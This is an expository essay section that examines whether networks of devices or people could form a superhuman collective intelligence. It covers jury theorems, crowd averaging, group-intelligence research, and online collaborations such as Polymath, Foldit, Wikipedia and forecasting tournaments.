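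This measures survival and is a poor guide to problem-solving ability. In *Planetary Intelligence*, Lineweaver (2022) asks whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. He sees no sensible way to rank biospheres on a single scale of intelligence, and Frank and colleagues offer only a schematic one. Lineweaver also objects that maturity normally leads to old age and death, and that if mature technospheres commonly lasted for billions of years, astronomers might have seen signs of one. He concludes that the idea is a "useful fiction" that may encourage people to look after the Earth. Frank called his paper speculative in an interview with the radio network WPR.

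In *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, Briggs more bluntly rejects even the smaller examples, arguing that slime mould merely follows an algorithm. This argument is too broad, since it would also exclude a computer program that proves new theorems. Lineweaver's objection is better, and it implies that planetary intelligence is more a goal for civilisation than a description of a mind.

The concept also differs from Digital Gaia by including governments and other human institutions as part of the intelligence. Frank and colleagues say that a benevolent dictator would arguably not count, because control would be local. By the same reasoning, an AI in one company's data centre would not count even if its sensors covered the Earth.

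### Do AI models on devices revive the idea?

Treder (2008) objected in *Vinge's Singularity* that networking millions of computers the size of sand grains might supply the hardware for superintelligence but not the software. Language models have weakened this objection. A model with three billion weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run on a good phone, so an object no longer needs a programmer to anticipate every request. But an intelligent doorbell and an intelligent thermostat remain separate devices unless they can pool what they learn.

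Federated learning does this to some extent. Each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back the changed weights, and a server averages them:

*w* = Σ*ₖ* (*nₖ* / *n*) · *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the weight from device *k*, *nₖ* is the number of examples it trained on and *n* is the total number of examples. If one phone trains on 300 examples and gets a weight of 0.6, and another trains on 100 and gets 0.2, the new shared weight is 0.5. Google has used the method to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards. It is probably the closest we have to a learning rule for Digital Gaia, because every device benefits from data that stays on the others.

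It still depends on a central server, and communication makes it slow for large models. Three billion weights at two bytes each come to 6 gigabytes. A home connection uploading 20 megabits a second would take 40 minutes to send them, while a fast link between data-centre chips takes less than a hundredth of a second. Researchers have found ways to train with much less frequent exchanges, which narrows the gap, but developers have so far trained the leading models in data centres.

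Use is also at an early stage. Hitachi uses AI agents to monitor and maintain 30,000 pieces of industrial equipment, but IoT Analytics considers most such industrial projects to be in their infancy. infoWire.pl's *Raport Ericsson Mobility* (2026) reports that Ericsson, a network company, believes personal AI agents and AI in physical machines have not yet spread widely.

More likely, AI systems in data centres will gain access to billions of sensors and actuators, while small models on the devices handle urgent or private tasks. That would be the AI route with more ways to sense and act on the world. Someone whose car, heating and front door began acting together might not notice whether the intelligence was in the devices or in a data centre. This outcome would also fit Vinge's original 1993 remark better than the separate route he later developed from it.

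## When groups outperform their members

Vinge's network route, unlike Digital Gaia, uses people as its components. It leads to superhuman intelligence only if a very large group can do much better than its most capable member, which depends on how the group combines what its members know. Mathematicians have worked out what happens when people vote, average their guesses or take turns at a problem, and psychologists have tested small groups in the laboratory.

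### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with probability *p*, and one person's being right makes nobody else more likely to be right. The probability of a correct majority is then

*P* = Σ*ₖ* C(*n*, *k*) · *pᵏ* · (1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

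where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is 98 per cent, and it approaches 100 as the crowd grows. Below one half the effect reverses: 101 voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 2 per cent of the time.

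The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the conclusion that huge crowds are infallible, mainly because real votes are not independent. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest, and each juror is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent when it is misleading. Each juror is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, but if their votes are otherwise independent, the majority of a huge jury is right in only about 80 per cent of cases, because it is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

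| Voters | Correct majority, independent votes | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The large jury gets every sound case right and every misleading case wrong. Adding jurors helps considerably up to a point, after which only better evidence helps. According to the encyclopedia, the difficulty comes from a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. Across all cases, the jurors are competent but not independent. In the misleading cases alone, their remaining errors may well be independent, but the jurors are no longer competent.

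### Averages

Many questions have a number for an answer, and a group can average its guesses. The social scientist Scott Page calls the basic result the diversity prediction theorem. If the true value is *θ*, the guesses are *sᵢ* and their average is *c*, then

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* (*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 50-kilogram crate.

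| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 100 | 144 |
| Ben | 49 | 1 | 9 |
| Cara | 67 | 289 | 225 |
| Average | 52 | 130 | 126 |

The crowd's squared error is 130 − 126 = 4, so it is wrong by 2 kilograms, far less than its typical member. By the formula, a crowd's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors. A crowd can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where Ben is wrong by only 1 kilogram.

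More diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate. If Cara guesses 97 instead of 67, diversity rises from 126 to 626, but the average squared error rises more, from 130 to 770, and the crowd is wrong by 12 kilograms. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses this asymmetry between ability and diversity, and accuses Page of making a basic mathematical error when he uses the theorem to argue for diversity.

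### Errors that people share

How much a larger crowd helps depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* judges has errors with variance *σ*² that average out to zero over many questions, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the group's average contains *n* terms of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rσ*², all divided by *n*², which simplifies to *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent judges would have a variance of *σ*² divided by their number, so the correlated judges are worth

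*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At *r* = 0.1, which is a weak correlation, ten judges are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. No crowd with that correlation is worth more than ten, even if it includes everyone alive. At *r* = 0.5 the ceiling is two. Past the first few dozen people it is therefore much more useful to find judges who err differently than to find more judges, which is also an argument for mixing people with AI systems. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

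Talking to one another tends to make people's errors more alike. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of a border, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, while others saw the group's average or everybody's answers. The students who saw others' answers gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their groups became no more accurate. This can happen because, by the diversity theorem, individual error and diversity fall by the same amount when guesses bunch around an unchanged average, so the typical member becomes more accurate but the group does not.

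Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that social influence made group averages more accurate when it was spread equally across a network, because people with poor guesses changed them more than people with good ones. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group drifted towards that person's opinion, whether or not it was accurate.

### Diversity against ability

Voting and averaging combine finished answers. People can also combine methods, with one person taking over where another gets stuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that diversity helps in problem solving because people combine methods in this way. The best-known version of the idea is in an earlier paper by Lu Hong and Page, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which reported that a randomly chosen team outperformed a team of the best individual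 performers.

Their main evidence was a computer simulation in which programs search a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height, where a higher point is a better solution. Each program has three step sizes, which it tries in turn. It moves whenever a step leads to a higher point and stops when none does. In a team, the next program starts where the last one stopped. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with steps of 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different programs. Teams of nine random programs reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best, and did better on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 rings. The best programs on any one ring use similar steps, so they tend to get stuck in the same places.

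Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and Romaniega gives a small example that meets its conditions. The example has four possible solutions, and the table shows where each solver stops from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 does best alone, averaging 0.75 over the four starts, against 0.69 for each of the others. But any number of copies of Solver 1 will stay stuck at b. All three solvers together always reach d, since Solver 2 gets from b to c and Solver 1 from c to d. Even the two weaker solvers together average 0.81.

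The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem just restates its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that no solver always succeeds alone and that at every point short of the best, some solver can make progress. A team with every type of solver must therefore succeed. Under the theorem's conditions, the rival team consists of copies of one solver. Thompson illustrates this with six types of solver, picked by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every type at least once, producing the "diverse" team. Ten thousand throws will pick the best type well over fifty times, so the fifty "best" solvers are all copies of it. Thompson notes that ten copies of a house-painting program would all paint the same wall, whereas ten human painters would probably share out the house. An employer never has to choose between a varied team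 and copies of one applicant, but someone running many copies of one AI model might face a similar choice.

Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page first stated it, but adding a condition about ties rules it out. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses most of the other criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values the point that random selection matters to the result. Thompson went further, claiming that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulation's result, because teams built for maximum diversity did worse than typical random ones. Whether they do worse depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure counts the positions in which two solvers' lists of steps differ, so solvers with the same three steps in a different order can count as completely different. Grim and colleagues instead built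 teams that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, also defends the diversity interpretation.

The simulation's result is real but narrow. On a ring of random heights, a solver's success doesn't predict how it will do on the next ring, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by setting random heights only at intervals and joining them with straight lines. Solvers that did well on one smooth ring then did well on others, as real experts do, and once the average interval passed about four points, the team of the best solvers did slightly better than the random team. When solvers could use a wider range of steps, the random team did better again. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude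 that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models of this type can't reliably show when.

### The cost of coordination

None of these models charges the group for communicating. In a group of *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which makes 10 pairs for 5 people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of it with each other member. The time left for the work itself is

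*n* · (40 − 0.5(*n* − 1)) hours

Ten people have 355 hours left between them, and forty have 820, the most any team of this kind can have. Eighty people have 40 hours left, the same as one person working alone. The software engineer Fred Brooks made a similar argument in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. His account also included the time existing staff spend training newcomers.

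Large organisations survive because most of their members never talk to each other. A hierarchy of 100 people needs only 99 links, one between each person below the top and their superior. But news from one department to another has to go up and down the chain, and each manager on the way passes on a summary. Shared documents and market prices also reduce the need for people to talk in pairs. All these arrangements work best when a person can finish one part of a task without knowing much about the rest.

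### A general factor in group performance

If some groups are better than others at almost everything, it may be possible to measure a group's intelligence much as Spearman measured a person's. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested this idea with 699 people in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiation and other tasks, then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance between groups, while the next factor accounted for only 18 per cent. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the corresponding figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

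A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at draughts, so it accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance with so few groups. In the second study, where the final task was architectural design, individual intelligence predicted how well people did alone, but the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well groups did. Groups had higher *c* scores when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when they shared speaking turns more equally, and when more of them were women. The effect of having more women seemed to be mostly due to women doing better on the eyes test.

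Random assignment to groups may partly explain why members' intelligence predicts group performance only weakly. Averages vary less than individual scores, so if groups of three are drawn at random from a population with a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the groups' averages have a standard deviation of only about 9. Three earlier meta-analyses, cited in *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.28.

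Woolley's team has found the factor again several times. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found it both in groups that met in person and in groups that communicated only by text. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance on average. How a group worked together best predicted its score, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. This result gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

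Other researchers have had much less success. Rowe and colleagues collected 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least partly. The independent results also conflict with one another. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested 86 online groups and found that the groups' scores on different tasks hardly correlated, though Rowe and colleagues doubt that those tasks suited an intelligence test. In an LSE post about their study, *Do groups of smart people perform better*, Barlow and Dennis conclude that performance depends more on the task and on how a group communicates than on its members' intelligence, except in tasks such as brainstorming that need no consensus. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find a strong general factor, but members' average intelligence explained about 80 per cent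 of it.

Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task. This is half the 2010 figure and accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance. Nearly all those samples came from Woolley's own team. Rowe, Hattie and Munro then tested 85 students in 29 groups for *High-performing teams* (2024). Two factors fitted the results better than one, and none of the three traits from 2010 predicted a group's score, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. They also point out that Riedl and colleagues pooled only studies that used their own team's tests. The original team has since described a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed a dataset of the same size and found three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, under the general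 one.

Groups probably differ somewhat in general ability, and good habits of working together probably explain some of the difference. But the factor measures differences between groups, so it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. Studies of groups of two to six people are also weak evidence about groups of a million.

### Groups and their best members

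Larry Michaelsen and colleagues made a more relevant comparison in 1989, when they had students in 222 course teams take tests first alone and then together. They found that 97 per cent of the teams outscored their best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson replied that a team can do this without any special group ability. If one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 7 of a test and another knows the answers to questions 4 to 10, each scores 7 alone, but together they can score 10 by using the answers of whoever knows them. This is a fair point, but Vinge's scenario requires only that a group be very capable, and a group that could reliably identify which member knew the answer would be.

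Groups can also outperform their members at reasoning. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave people a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. Solvers proposed sums in letters, received the answers in letters and used them to work out the code. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did only as well as the better of two individuals, and groups of five had no advantage over groups of three. When someone proposes a sound step in such a puzzle, the others can see that it is right.

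Groups do much worse when they can't tell who is right. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. When the facts in that candidate's favour were spread among the members, so that each started with a misleading selection, only a minority did. The members still had enough information between them to choose correctly, but they mostly discussed what they already had in common. Even brainstorming suffers when people do it in the same room. In 1958 Donald Taylor and colleagues found that four people working separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four working together. Later experiments suggest that the main reason is having to wait for a turn to speak.

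### Which tasks gain from numbers

Groups outperform their members most when searching for a solution. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, which comes to 63 per cent for 100 people and over 99 per cent for 500. The group must be able to recognise a correct solution, as with a proof, a password or a repaired program. Output also grows almost in proportion to the number of workers when work divides into separate pieces, as in translating a library. Large online projects depend on both kinds of task.

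As a group grows, its estimates and judgements improve quickly at first and then level off, at a point that depends on how much its members' information and biases overlap. Tasks that require everyone to avoid mistakes get harder as the group grows. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of giving away a secret, 100 people will keep it only 37 per cent of the time.

A group's size helps least with a problem that no member has any chance of solving alone and nobody can divide. A group can solve such a problem only if its members make partial progress that others can recognise and build on, as Solver 1 and Solver 2 do between b and d. Science often works this way over decades, but the slow step is usually finding the next intermediate result, and adding people speeds that up only if they bring methods that the current researchers lack.

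## Mass online collaboration as a test

Experiments on small groups are weak evidence about networks of thousands, but since the late 1990s several projects have had thousands of people work on one problem over the Internet. Such a project is evidence of superhuman intelligence only if it reaches a result that no individual or small team of experts could have reached with the same tools. Networks should also do this in more than one field, because superhuman intelligence means outperforming people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

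Extra labour alone does not make a crowd superhumanly intelligent. In the Galaxy Zoo project, which began in 2007, volunteers sorted almost 900,000 galaxies by shape. The work would have taken one astronomer years, but each judgement was within one person's ability. Speed is harder to classify, because a crowd that did in weeks what experts would need decades to do would have something like Vinge's weak superhumanity, in which a human-level mind runs faster.

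### Kasparov versus the World

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who cared to vote. Each side had a day for each move. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 advised the World team, an arrangement Kasparov apparently suggested himself, according to Krush and Regan (1999) in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*. People could vote for a coach's suggestion or their own move, and the World would play whichever move got the most votes (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999).

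About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, many of them weak players. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. A reader of his essay explained why weak votes did so little harm. If half the voters pick at random from 30 possible moves and the other half divide equally between two sensible ones, each poor move gets about 80 votes and each sensible one more than 1,300. Such voting filters out scattered blunders, but someone still has to find the good moves.

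According to Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular analysts. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was the coach who worked most closely with them. The unexpected queen move she recommended on move 10 led to unfamiliar positions. She also kept a public tree of possible moves, with the best arguments for and against each, so that people did not waste time on lines others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

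The World still had drawing chances after 50 moves, and then its coordination broke down:

- On move 51 the bulletin board solidly backed a king move, but a weaker pawn move narrowly won. Some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said that was impossible, until one team member supplied 5 per cent of a later vote by himself.
- On move 52 two other coaches disagreed with Krush, and their inferior king move won by a small margin.
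- On move 54 the World made a pawn move that lost the game in theory. Later analysis suggested that a queen move would have drawn.
- On move 58 an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

The World resigned after move 62. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other, so the World plainly played far above the level of its average voter. It is less clear that the World played better than a small expert team would have. The same reader of Nielsen's essay pointed out that Kasparov owed much of his superiority to preparation and calculating in his head. Having a day per move, books to consult and a board to move pieces on reduces both advantages. The reader would have backed three weaker grandmasters analysing together. Nielsen replied that Krush drew on ideas from a large number of people.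 Both points can be true, since the crowd could widen the search while a few strong players judged its ideas.

In 2025 more than 143,000 people, with five coaches, drew a chess game with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player in the world. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that on move five 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and that it failed by only 700 votes. Scattered errors cancel out in a vote, but a tempting mistake attracts votes as a good move does. Neither this game nor Kasparov's 1999 game against the world shows superhuman play by today's standard, because computers have improved so much. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* calls that improvement perhaps the biggest change since 1999. A chess program on a phone would now beat Carlsen or the crowd.

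### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible, and invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. One case of the theorem concerns strings of *n* digits that use only 1, 2 and 3. A "line" is a set of three strings made by filling one or more chosen positions with all 1s, then all 2s, then all 3s, while the other digits stay the same. The pattern 2xx, for example, gives 211, 222 and 233. If you select any fixed share *δ* of the strings, however small, your selection must contain a line once *n* is large enough. The same holds for larger sets of digits.

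Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with difficult methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof. The participants found one and published it under the joint pen name D. H. J. Polymath. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) also gives the first estimate of how large *n* has to be. For three digits, it is enough for *n* to be a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is some constant times 1/*δ*².

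The Polymath group had a convincing outline of a proof after about six weeks. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments and 23 people who had made notable contributions. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Another mathematician, Tim Austin, released a different proof at almost the same time and described Polymath's work as crucial to it. The open discussion evidently sped everyone up, but a small expert team could probably have found the proof.

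Later projects had mixed results. Gil Kalai, who helped to run some of them, told Ball (2014) that the fourth and seventh led to interesting results, the third and fifth produced approaches but no definite results, and the second, sixth and ninth hardly got going. The fifth worked on Paul Erdős's problem about sequences of plus and minus ones. Terence Tao, an exceptional mathematician, solved it on his own in 2015, using a step from the stalled project and a suggestion from a reader of his blog.

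The eighth project gives a numerical example of the same relation between a crowd and individuals. Mathematicians have long believed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2, but until 2013 nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number. Yitang Zhang then proved it for 70 million, and a crowd began working to reduce that number.

| When | Proven distance | Who |
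|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang |
| End of June 2013 | Under 7,000 | Polymath |
| After about three months | 4,680 | Polymath |
| Late 2013 | 600 | James Maynard |
| 2014 | 246 | Polymath with Maynard |

*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) compares the work to a factory production line. Five loosely connected groups each improved one part of Zhang's argument and passed the result on, so a gain in one estimate soon lowered the final bound on prime gaps. Tao kept returning because ten minutes' effort might earn him a brief world record. The method was excellent at getting the most out of an existing idea, but the ideas that changed the problem came from Zhang and Maynard. Maynard's argument was also simpler than the one the project had refined for months.

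A few people also did most of the work within the projects. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) studied five projects that led to publications, with 57 to 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In the fifth, the most active 20 per cent wrote that share. Projects with more contributors had more posts per person, and a single remark from an occasional participant could change the direction of the work. Because all five projects succeeded, the study cannot show that having more occasional participants makes success more likely.

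On harder problems, the work seems to be concentrated among even fewer people. Tao had also set groups to work on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and they solved every one within 48 hours. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues found that fewer people dominated the research discussions than dominated the Olympiad ones. They also found that important comments were hard to recognise. Their best programs did better than chance at picking out the comments that participants had marked as highlights, and graduate students in applied mathematics did about as well. A group will have trouble building on a partial step if it cannot easily tell that the step matters.

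Leadership was another constraint. In *Crowd-Sourcing* (Ball, 2014), Tao said that a project needs an active leader to organise the discussion, or the first burst of activity soon fades. Only six of the 16 projects that Gargiulo and colleagues counted had led to a peer-reviewed publication. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Niki Kittur, who studies online collaboration, called the first project "a bit of a perfect storm", because people happened to be trying out new ways of working together online.

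### The Equational Theories Project

Polymath's leaders had to read and check what people posted, which limited how far a project could grow. In September 2024 Tao launched a project in which a computer did most of the checking. It concerned operations that combine two elements of a set into one, as addition does with numbers. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, where ◇ is the operation. Participants tried to work out which laws imply which others.

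If *x* ◇ *y* is the average of *x* and *y*, the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. But grouping does, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1. The law about order therefore doesn't imply the law about grouping. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors answered all of them by April 2025.

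People devised general methods and built special examples for the difficult cases. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed logical rules, handled large batches of questions. Contributors then wrote the results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so strangers did not have to trust one another's mathematics. Scripts tracked the tasks and let only one person claim each at a time. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so experienced maintainers still reviewed the definitions and the code.

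Most of the 22 million answers needed little thought. About 37 per cent of the implications were true, but only 10,657 of those needed a direct proof. The rest followed from these, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. A small neural network trained on 5 per cent of the answers predicted the rest with 99.6 per cent accuracy. But perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate, one-off constructions. The hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

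The project worked partly because its tasks ranged from easy to very hard and were mostly independent, so beginners could help and any method could settle some of them. A few experts using the same provers might have answered nearly all the questions, though the solutions to the last cases combined techniques from several people. The project's more general achievement was letting a group grow without anyone having to check all its work. This approach helps only where a computer can verify the answer, which excludes most questions in politics, history or business.

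### Foldit

In Foldit, an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, players fold proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that usually settles into a shape with low energy. Players pull and twist a three-dimensional model on the screen and earn higher scores for shapes with lower estimated energy. They need no training in biochemistry.

In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues compared the players with Rosetta, the leading prediction program of the time, on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players did better on five and about as well on three. They were more willing than the program to make a structure temporarily worse in order to reach a better one. Players also wrote and shared small programs to automate their moves. The most popular of these was very similar to an improved method that Rosetta's scientists had developed but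 not yet published.

The best-known success came in 2011 with an enzyme from a monkey virus related to HIV. Scientists had X-ray data on it but had failed for more than a decade to work out its shape. Within three weeks, a team of Foldit players, improving one another's models in turn, produced one good enough for the scientists to solve the structure from the data. In 2012, players redesigned part of another enzyme and made it more than 18 times as active. In 2019, Brian Koepnick and colleagues reported that 56 of 146 proteins that players had designed from scratch folded stably in the laboratory.

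Solving the virus enzyme's structure came closer to fairly passing the test than anything in Polymath, because experts and their software had tried and failed. But the crowd mainly helped by bringing a few unusually gifted players to the problem. Those players also needed a scoring rule, written by scientists, to tell good shapes from bad ones. Their advantage over software did not last, because in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

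### Wikipedia

Wikipedia covers far more subjects than any of these projects. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 Wikipedia science articles with their counterparts in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors and omissions in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article against three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Britannica* disputed the method, and *Nature* stood by it. The comparison covered only science, where editors can usually settle a dispute by looking something up.

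Estimates of how many people wrote Wikipedia depend on what is counted. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales found in the early years that the most active 2 per cent of users had made almost three quarters of the edits. The programmer Aaron Swartz objected in 2006 that many of those edits were small corrections, and that occasional visitors had written most of the text in the articles he examined. A larger study by Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues in 2007 counted how often people read each editor's words, and found that 0.1 per cent of editors had written almost half of what readers saw.

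No person or small team could have written Wikipedia, which has more than seven million articles in English alone. This is an enormous gain in breadth, but most of it comes from combining what different people already knew or could find in a library. In the terms of the global brain, Wikipedia is an excellent memory, but it is deliberately not a place for working out new conclusions. Under its policy of "no original research", an article may contain only conclusions that a published source has already reached. An editor who noticed that two articles together implied a cure for a disease would be expected to publish the finding elsewhere first.

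### Forecasting crowds

Forecasting covers many subjects and has a clear measure of success. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Its standard measure was the Brier score, on which lower is better. In one common form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.09, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

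The winning team, the Good Judgment Project of Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and pooled their forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then made the pooled figure more extreme:

*P* = *pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*)

Here *p* is the weighted average and *a* is a number above 1. If *a* is 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes about 84 per cent. The adjustment makes the forecast more extreme because forecasters who each hold a different piece of the evidence are more cautious than someone who held all of it would be. If they all rely on the same news story, the adjustment only exaggerates their shared error.

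Pooled forecasts were much better than the typical forecaster's, but choosing the right people mattered more than having many. From thousands of forecasters, the project selected the best 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, and put them into teams of about a dozen. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that these teams beat prediction markets, in which much larger numbers of people trade on the outcome, by 15 to 30 per cent.

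AI has since come close to human forecasters. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people on 31 questions. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, superforecasters still led in October 2025, scoring 0.081 against the best model's 0.101 (lower is better). At the time, the institute projected that models would draw level around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so superforecasters may already have lost their lead.

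### What AI has done to online communities

Decompilation means recreating source code from a finished program. Hobbyists do it to old video games so that they can modify them, preserve them or run them on new machines. A moderately large game used to take a group of active volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools for this work and tracked its progress, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, said AI had "broken" the community side of decompilation.

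Encounter accepted that AI makes the work much faster when people guide and review it, but it damaged cooperation. People copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and released barely working versions without helping the original group, a practice Encounter called "hostile forks". It became impossible to keep track of which projects people were leading. The site had used a rising percentage to keep volunteers motivated, much as Polymath used a falling distance between primes, but that percentage meant little once anyone could raise it by paying for more computing. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

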